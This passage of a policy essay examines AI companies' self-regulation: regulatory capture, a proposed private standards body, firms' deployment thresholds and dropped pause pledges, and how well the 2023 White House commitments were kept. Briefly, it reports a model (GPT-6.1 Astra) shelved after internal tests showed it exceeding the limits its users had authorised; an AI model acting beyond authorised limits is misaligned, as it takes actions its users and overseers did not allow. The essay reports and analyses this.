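The accord's signatories accept that writing their four layers of controls and audits into law may make sense. A critic could argue that the public needs a law specifying when a developer must withhold a dangerous model, and that a law requiring only audits would displace it. Carpenter and Moss would accept the critic's claim about what the public needs as an account of the public interest, although a libertarian could dispute it.

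The charge of capture is unproven. Critics can't yet point to a change in policy, because no such law exists. If Congress took one of the proposals Tam describes, kept the audits and removed the power to suspend a system, critics could cite a definite change, but they would also need to show that the companies had worked for it. At present outsiders don't know who wrote the line about codification, or whether any company asked for something stronger.

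According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework specifies preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, the states could lose their rules immediately, before the federal thresholds were written. The state laws would also provide a baseline for measuring the change in regulation.

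In August 2025, OpenAI suggested to Governor Gavin Newsom that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI made the request openly, and avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but this was an unusually direct attempt to use a voluntary agreement in place of a legal duty.

California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the best candidate so far for corrosive capture. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from releasing covered models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which instead requires developers to disclose thresholds they choose themselves. This change followed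 company lobbying against the proposed ban, but Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that the bill singled out the most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. Some independent researchers also opposed the bill. The case therefore meets part of the test for corrosive capture, but the evidence that lobbying caused the change is weak.

### The moat charge

Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark has become a common charge against the leading developers. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says more explicitly that the companies are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

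A rule can keep competitors out of a market without mentioning them. If an annual audit costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million spends 12.5%. The accord doesn't bind the start-up, but the start-up would face this burden if a legislature made the four layers compulsory for everyone, or if large customers began to insist on them.

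Legislators can prevent most of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. If incumbents mainly wanted protection from competitors, they would probably resist such exemptions.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees with Ferguson. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, which gives him an obvious interest in saying so but doesn't make him wrong. His objection about who writes the rules is stronger than the objection about cost, because an exemption for small companies would not answer it.

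There is little evidence of why AI companies ask for regulation. A company would ask for it whether it wanted to exclude rivals or feared its own technology. The companies also disagreed about what to ask for. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one.

People can also support the same campaign for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the laws were good for business. An AI company may likewise have some employees who support regulation on principle and others who support it because it is good for business.

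### A FINRA without the government

Gomez's complaint applies most directly to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning together. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can discipline or expel those that break the rules. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions.

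The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026), who proposed one in April, says that Google adopted the structure in June in a framework for federal AI governance. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a body run by independent experts, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's recommendations.

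By September the government had dropped out of the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they had first wanted federal oversight.

Reports differ on how far the plan has got. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the companies as both working on the body and exploring it. The Information's sources hoped for a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There appears to be no report of a launch as of 4 December, so it is best to treat the body as a plan.

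Without a government supervisor, the authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes Thomas's list of the model's key features: mandatory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto what the body does. FINRA's rules also bind members with the force of law. A purely private authority could have industry funding, but a company that disliked its deployment threshold could leave or never join. Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would apply to such an authority as it does to a joint statement.

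Supervision matters because self-regulators sometimes protect their members. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers who had kept trading costs high for investors. The association had to promise $100 million for better oversight. If the AI companies' authority ignored a member's dangerous release, no agency could censure the authority.

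By Carpenter and Moss's test, the authority is a warning sign but not yet a case of capture. Moving from a supervised body to an unsupervised one suits the industry, but it has not changed any law. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that only Congress can give a private body powers like FINRA's, so companies that don't want to wait can build only the private part. That explanation would be less convincing if the companies later cited the authority as a reason for Congress not to act.

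### What the companies have asked for

Several companies have asked for binding law, which is the best reply to the charge that they use voluntary promises to pre-empt it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026. Anthropic's would create a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed state bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, when much of the industry opposed state rules, which a company that only wanted to head off legislation would be unlikely to do.

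A company's support for a law is good evidence of its commitment to safety only if the law would burden the company. SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to do what it already did, so its endorsement was weaker evidence than one from a company with no safety policy would have been. It was still some evidence, because Anthropic gave up the freedom to drop its policy later.

AI companies have no single position on regulation, and sometimes one company is divided. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Zuckerberg argued in September that AI labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

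A related argument is that laws are often based on voluntary practice. Legislators who copy arrangements that already work avoid requiring tests that nobody knows how to run. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish the kind of safety frameworks that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice now call for. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026, set out a plan to develop good practice with companies. This could later inform formal technical standards, though the institute stressed that it did not want to mandate requirements.

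Governments may also copy the gaps in voluntary statements. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Australia's proposed duties, which cover security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, incident reports and published frameworks. The list looks much like the joint statements, and it does not include a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. The government could still add one, since it has not drafted the bill. Such copying can happen without regulatory capture, because a busy official looking for a template will find that the companies have supplied one.

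Legislators can also adopt vague wording from texts that nobody means to become law. On 4 December King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not designed to shape future regulation. One of them gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and a legislator could easily copy that phrase without deciding what is proportionate.

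Companies can also influence a law after it passes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert report that preceded the law and has since become Anthropic's head of global affairs. This is not evidence of capture, because he worked on the report before joining Anthropic and such moves are common in a field with few experts. But when so few people advise governments and represent companies, officials may come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable without anyone lobbying them.

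### Telling capture from honest preparation

A company preparing honestly for regulation and one trying to steer it will both sign statements, publish frameworks and praise sensible laws. Their behavior should differ when a bill would go against their interests.

| What to look at | Suggests capture | Suggests honest preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that let officials stop a release | The company praises the bill in public and lobbies to remove that power | It defends the power when others attack it |
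| Federal law that overrides state laws | It wants the override now and the thresholds later | It accepts the override only if federal rules are at least as strict |
| Costs for small developers | It opposes exemptions for models that pose little danger | It supports exemptions and shares its tests |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | It cites the authority as a reason for Congress to wait | It asks Congress to put an agency in charge of the authority |
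| Rules that mainly restrict the leading companies | It opposes them | It supports them, with wording that a court could enforce |

The last row is probably the most informative. A wish to raise barriers to entry can't explain why a company would support a rule that falls mainly on itself, such as a threshold for using its most capable models internally. Such a threshold wouldn't affect a start-up without a frontier model. Amodei's November proposal for speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves is evidence of this kind, because it would mainly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals. It will be better evidence if Anthropic still supports the limits once they are written into a bill with specific numbers.

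American companies must publicly disclose what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which clauses they want removed. Information about those clauses usually comes from legislators' staff, leaks or lawsuits. In the tobacco case, most of the internal documents that revealed what the companies knew came out in the 1990s, about forty years after the Frank Statement.

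## How companies set deployment thresholds for themselves

If a joint statement leaves out a deployment threshold, each signatory can set its own or do without one. But in an earlier statement, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set their own thresholds, publish them and follow them.

### The Seoul commitments

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to state the point at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable". They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that point, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

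This clause is stronger than anything in the White House accord or the Paris Call, which cites the Seoul commitments. It covers development as well as release, and makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company decides for itself what is intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields explains in its summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Pellworth, the invented developer with the forty volunteers, could declare the risk intolerable only if all forty took over the water utility. It could then release a model that let thirty-nine succeed and still keep its promise. The main deterrent is the embarrassment of having to publish such a threshold.

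The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs roughly in the week before the deadline, while xAI had only a draft, which it finalised in August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the French non-profit SaferAI, lists these seven and five others (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia) as having published a framework by late 2025. It lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM also signed at Seoul but is in neither group.

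Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still published nothing by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year. Mistral was already more than a year late when it signed the Paris Call in November.

### Five policies compared

The table compares the policies of five leading developers, based on the companies' own documents and the two assessments by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Some details may have changed since the summer.

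| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage by models | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
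| How a threshold is worded | Description of a capability | Description of a capability, at "High" and "Critical" levels | Description of a capability | Harmful outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them | Partly a number, for how often the model answers restricted questions |
| What crossing it triggers | Stronger safeguards; a pause only in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Safeguards; earlier pause pledge effectively void | Safeguards; pause pledge weakened | No procedure linking the result to a release decision |
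| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse it | Unclear | Company leadership; the board has no stated power over releases | Nobody named |
| Who may amend it | The board, after consulting a separate trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" | The company | The company |
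| Can a rival's conduct loosen it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to reviewers | Yes, according to reviewers | Yes, according to reviewers |

Only xAI's thresholds include a number, and its policy is otherwise the weakest. The draft policy also had specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's threshold on tests of hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them.

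Meta sets its thresholds by starting from a disaster rather than a test score. It takes an outcome, such as a fully automated break-in to a large company's well-defended network, and works back to the capabilities that would make it possible. This makes it easier to see why a capability matters. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Meta does not disclose the thresholds themselves.

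SaferAI also found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible. A model that adds nothing to what anyone can download adds little danger, but a series of small permitted increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the best model on the market enables five of forty volunteers to take over the water utility, and each developer's policy allows a new model to enable two more than the best existing one. Pellworth releases a model that enables seven. Its rival Quillon may then release one that enables nine, after which Pellworth may release one that enables eleven. Both companies have followed their policies, yet the final model exceeds the eight that Pellworth's fixed threshold would have allowed. OpenAI avoids this problem for biology and chemistry by comparing its models with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

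### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had the clearest stopping rule in the industry. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

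Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes the pledge to pause and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what remains as a conditional "consideration" of a pause.

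MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarises the reasons the company gave in its announcement. The capability thresholds had turned out blurrier than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements for the most dangerous models alone.

Anthropic may well be unable to protect its models against the best-equipped foreign intelligence services without government help, but it can pause without anyone's help. It could not both meet the requirements and keep developing on its own, and the old pledge was written for exactly that situation. The blurred thresholds are a problem, but Anthropic had already found a way to deal with them by applying the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out the danger.

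So the decision rests mostly on the company's argument about less careful competitors. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer, keeping the pledge could have made the world more dangerous. That might be true, but any company in Anthropic's position would like to believe it, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

In return, Anthropic's new policy requires regular risk reports, some of them externally reviewed, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the roadmap as a set of public goals on which the company will grade itself. Outsiders should therefore learn more about the dangers of Anthropic's models than before, but have less assurance about what the company will do when it finds a danger.

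In a later update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. Every company has always had that freedom, so the clarification commits Anthropic to nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI's thresholds had their hardest test so far in August. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

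On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. It then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

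On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. The release did not necessarily break OpenAI's policy, which allows the release of a Critical model once leadership judges the safeguards sufficient. The threshold led the company to warn the public, interrupt its training and restrict access. But nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards were good enough for release, because OpenAI had never published a figure like Pellworth's 99 blocked requests in 100.

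A critic had pointed out this gap more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, replied that it was still very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The same commentary called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high", and OpenAI's models reached it about sixteen months later.

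OpenAI was stricter with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release but shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the best example so far of an AI company withholding a finished product for safety reasons, and the decision doesn't seem to have come from a published threshold. OpenAI held the model back for exceeding its authorised limits, which is not among the main risks its framework tracks, though such a model could be more dangerous if it is also good at hacking. OpenAI did release a model that had reached a threshold it had defined in advance.

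OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to by shelving GPT-6.1. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, compares with Anthropic's latest model. The decision thus seems to have delayed the company by a couple of months at most, and releasing a misbehaving model after a summer of hacking incidents would have been bad for business anyway.

### The case for letting companies decide

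Defenders of self-governance can point to how quickly OpenAI acted on Astra. Its staff had the model, understood the tests and published their conclusion the next day. A regulator would first have needed access to the model, and then people who could interpret the results. Companies can also update their policies to cover new dangers without waiting for a legislature, as Google DeepMind did when it extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use.

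Another argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that it makes them more willing to test. If a law automatically barred every model above a certain score, developers would have a reason to write easy tests or stop testing early. A company that sets its own threshold can look hard for dangerous capabilities without a bad result automatically keeping its model off the market. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credit the leading developers with serious efforts to find such capabilities, including tests on versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests.

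However, the same reviewers found that none of the nine companies they examined had run trials with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone do harm. Pellworth runs this kind of test with its forty volunteers, and it is probably the most informative kind. OpenAI also told the institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Freedom from outside thresholds may make companies more willing to test, but it has not yet led them to run the tests from which outsiders would learn the most.

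### The case against

A company that sets its own deployment thresholds can change them when they become inconvenient. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since manipulation is hard to measure and other rules can deal with it. But when a company removes a risk from its list, it no longer has a threshold for that risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat if the company doesn't log and explain its changes.

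Companies also judge their own compliance. SaferAI scored twelve policies from 0% to 100% on many practices, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its internal safety group, but the board can reverse those decisions, a safeguard most companies don't promise.

These gaps are hard to excuse on the grounds that AI safety is a young field. Vague thresholds are partly a scientific problem, because nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. But a company with no independent check on its release decisions has mostly chosen not to have one. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company not widely seen as a leader in AI safety, commits to annual external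 audits of its compliance. (SaferAI helped write G42's policy, as the study discloses.)

### When a rival is not bound

Competition would be a problem even for a company with excellent tests and an honest board. Suppose Pellworth and Quillon each have a model above the threshold and must decide whether to release it. If they make the same choice, they split a $200 million market equally. If only one releases, it takes $180 million and the other gets $20 million. Every dangerous release also costs each company an expected $35 million, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry.

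The table shows what each company would earn, in millions of dollars.

| | Quillon withholds | Quillon releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Pellworth withholds** | Pellworth 100, Quillon 100 | Pellworth −15, Quillon 145 |
| **Pellworth releases** | Pellworth 145, Quillon −15 | Pellworth 30, Quillon 30 |

If Quillon withholds, Pellworth earns $145 million by releasing and $100 million by withholding. If Quillon releases, Pellworth earns $30 million by releasing and loses $15 million by withholding. Releasing is better by $45 million in both cases, and the same is true for Quillon. So both release and earn $30 million, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

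A penalty of more than $45 million for releasing a model above the threshold would solve the problem, because each company would then withhold such a model regardless of what the other did. For comparison, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

The size of a company's lead also matters. Suppose Pellworth is a year ahead, and withholding its model for a few months would cost it only $20 million in sales. That is less than the $35 million it would expect to lose from an accident, so Pellworth would withhold the model even without an agreement. This may explain why Anthropic would reportedly pause only if it had a significant lead. But a company with such a lead gives up little by pausing, and its promise is least useful in a close race, when the temptation to release is greatest.

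A clause that lets a company follow its rivals can sometimes make sense. If Pellworth and Quillon each promise to withhold as long as the other does, and each can respond quickly, neither gains much by deploying first, because the other would soon follow and both would end up with 30 instead of 100. This works only if each can see when the other has broken its promise. Quillon can see that Pellworth has released a model, but not what happened in Pellworth's tests, and it may see nothing if Pellworth uses the model only internally. If each company merely suspects the other of cheating, both promises can collapse even though neither company has broken its word.

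The table omits costs to the public. Suppose each dangerous release costs the public an expected $400 million. If Pellworth withholds while Quillon releases, Pellworth gives up $45 million and saves the public $400 million. On these numbers, a pause by one company is well worth it for society, though not for the company.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would hold if the numbers were different, either because a second dangerous model added little harm once the first was out or because Pellworth, having fallen behind, could no longer influence how Quillon and the government behaved. Either could be true of a particular danger. A second model that can design a known poison may add little harm, but one that might escape its developer's control adds its own chance of disaster. A single clause about competitors is therefore a crude way to handle every risk in a policy.

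The companies seem to be moving in the direction the table predicts. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception. A company that relied on such an exception to release a model above its own threshold would therefore struggle to claim that it had kept its 2024 promise, though it could avoid exceeding the threshold by raising it first.

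### How independent reviewers score the policies

The newest independent scores come from the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports on nine companies up to 3 June. It also sent each company a survey, and five returned it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. For the safety frameworks area, the experts considered how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, and could weigh these four points as they liked. The institute averaged their grades.

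SaferAI used a more mechanical method. It checked the text of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored phrases like "may consider" lower than firm commitments. The results for the five developers are below, along with their grades from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI, late 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, December 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
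|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The four companies in the index without a published framework did worse. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. In SaferAI's study, the median score for all twelve companies was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which matters most for a deployment threshold.

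Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B-, which is surprising because the company dropped its pause pledge between the two editions. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers also praised the new policy's detail, definitions and provisions for outside review, and these apparently counted for more. The panel also had a new member, so a change of one step may mean little. Still, the grade could mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether Anthropic would withhold a dangerous model.

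The index also calls for caution because the institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outside experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the experts and the questions. It also borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this part of the index, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Where they disagree, as on whether Meta or Google DeepMind was ahead in late 2025, it is probably because SaferAI gave credit only for explicit commitments in the framework itself.

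Both assessments also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a developer could score well with a good policy it doesn't follow. For example, SaferAI reports that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document in which developers normally report them.

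## How far AI companies kept their earlier joint promises

In July 2023, three years before the accord, leading AI companies made eight joint promises to the Biden White House. Five of the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) joined those commitments in 2023, while the sixth, xAI, did not. The companies' later conduct is useful evidence of how they treat a joint statement after signing it.

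### The eight commitments

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

- have employees and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned and which would let a thief run it
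- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are suitable
- research harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The text has no deployment threshold. Companies promised to publish the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment" but did not say what result would make a model unfit. Pellworth could have reported its eleven successful volunteers and still released the model the same day.

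Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

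In the July 2023 version, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders had therefore promised much less. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one, which made more sense for companies behind the frontier.

The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so the promises did not end with Biden's presidency. But the text does not specify who decides when a law meets that standard, or whether a state law like California's SB 53 would count.

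### How researchers scored the promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text, and answered them for each of the 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. A company earned a point for each question if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase required.

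Two of the researchers scored every question separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, which the researchers called substantial agreement. Two people who each said yes about half the time would agree on about half the answers by chance, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. The whole team then discussed the other 117 answers. Ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement, as were differences in how much detail the companies had published.

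The promise to reward outsiders who find flaws shows how much the researchers had to decide for themselves. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding security flaws. The text does not specify which flaws a programme must cover or who may take part.

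For the first half of the promise, the researchers gave a point only if a company's programme covered its flagship model, accepted outside participants and rewarded reports of safety problems. The company also had to publish enough about the programme for people to judge it. Anthropic's programme earned the point although it was invitation-only. Salesforce had a bounty programme aimed at AI-powered attacks, but earned no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems.

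The researchers' reading of the word "or" in the promise affected the scores more than any other decision. They scored the two halves of the promise as separate questions, so a company needed to do both for full marks. Adobe fully met the second half by extending its existing programme to its image generator, Firefly, but received only one point out of two. Companies scored an average of 34% for the commitment under this method. If either half had been enough, eight of the sixteen companies, or 50%, would have kept the promise.

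Other people read the same promise differently. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first group signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said OpenAI had failed to meet it because its bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for its position at the end of 2024, by which time it may have widened its programme. But Stein-Perlman also said the promise was worded so vaguely that even a programme excluding many problems with models arguably complied.

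### Which companies scored well

The average score was 52% in Wang and colleagues' journal abstract and 53% in the full table of results. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

| When they signed | Companies | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | Inflection 37%, OpenAI 83% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | Adobe and Stability AI 37%, IBM 53% |
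| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% | – |

Later signatories had less time to act and to publish evidence. This matters for Apple, which had only about five months, but much less for the September group, which had more than fifteen months compared with about seventeen for the July group. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the commitments suited the July group's businesses better. This is plausible, since all the models named as examples in the July text came from companies in that group.

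The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned credit on up to two of the 30 questions, but this explains at most about 7 of the roughly 33 points between the groups.

The effect of signing early is hard to separate from the effect of belonging to the forum, because every member signed in July 2023. Inflection is the only company that signed then without joining the forum, and its 37% is similar to the scores of the September group. This suggests that signing early is not enough for a high score, though a single company is weak evidence.

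Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. However, the study is inconsistent about Palantir. Its detailed tables give the company full marks by default because the researchers did not believe it develops frontier models. With that score, the average rises to 23% and ten companies have zero.

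Default points also inflated the best result, an average of 92% for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate either, but received full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without the default points for Palantir's weights and for these eight companies that received full marks, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%.

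### Whether precise wording helped

Wang and colleagues recommend wording future commitments more precisely, but their scores do not show that companies keep precise promises more often. The table compares the four promises in the seventh commitment, which the researchers call exceptionally broad, with five more specific ones.

| Promise | Wording | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
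| Advance AI safety research | Loose | 12 |
| Protect children | Loose | 11 |
| Advance privacy | Loose | 10 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Loose | 2 |
| Publish the model's capabilities | Specific | 16 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Specific | 5 |
| Publish results of adversarial tests | Specific | 5 |
| Test for every risk on a list | Specific | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific | 1, or 2 with Palantir's default point |

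The specific promises include both the best-kept and the worst-kept in the table. A company's interest in keeping a promise seems to matter more than how the promise is worded. For example, the three promises about publishing come from the same commitment and are about equally clear, but publishing what a model can do also advertises it, while publishing how testers made it misbehave can put customers off.

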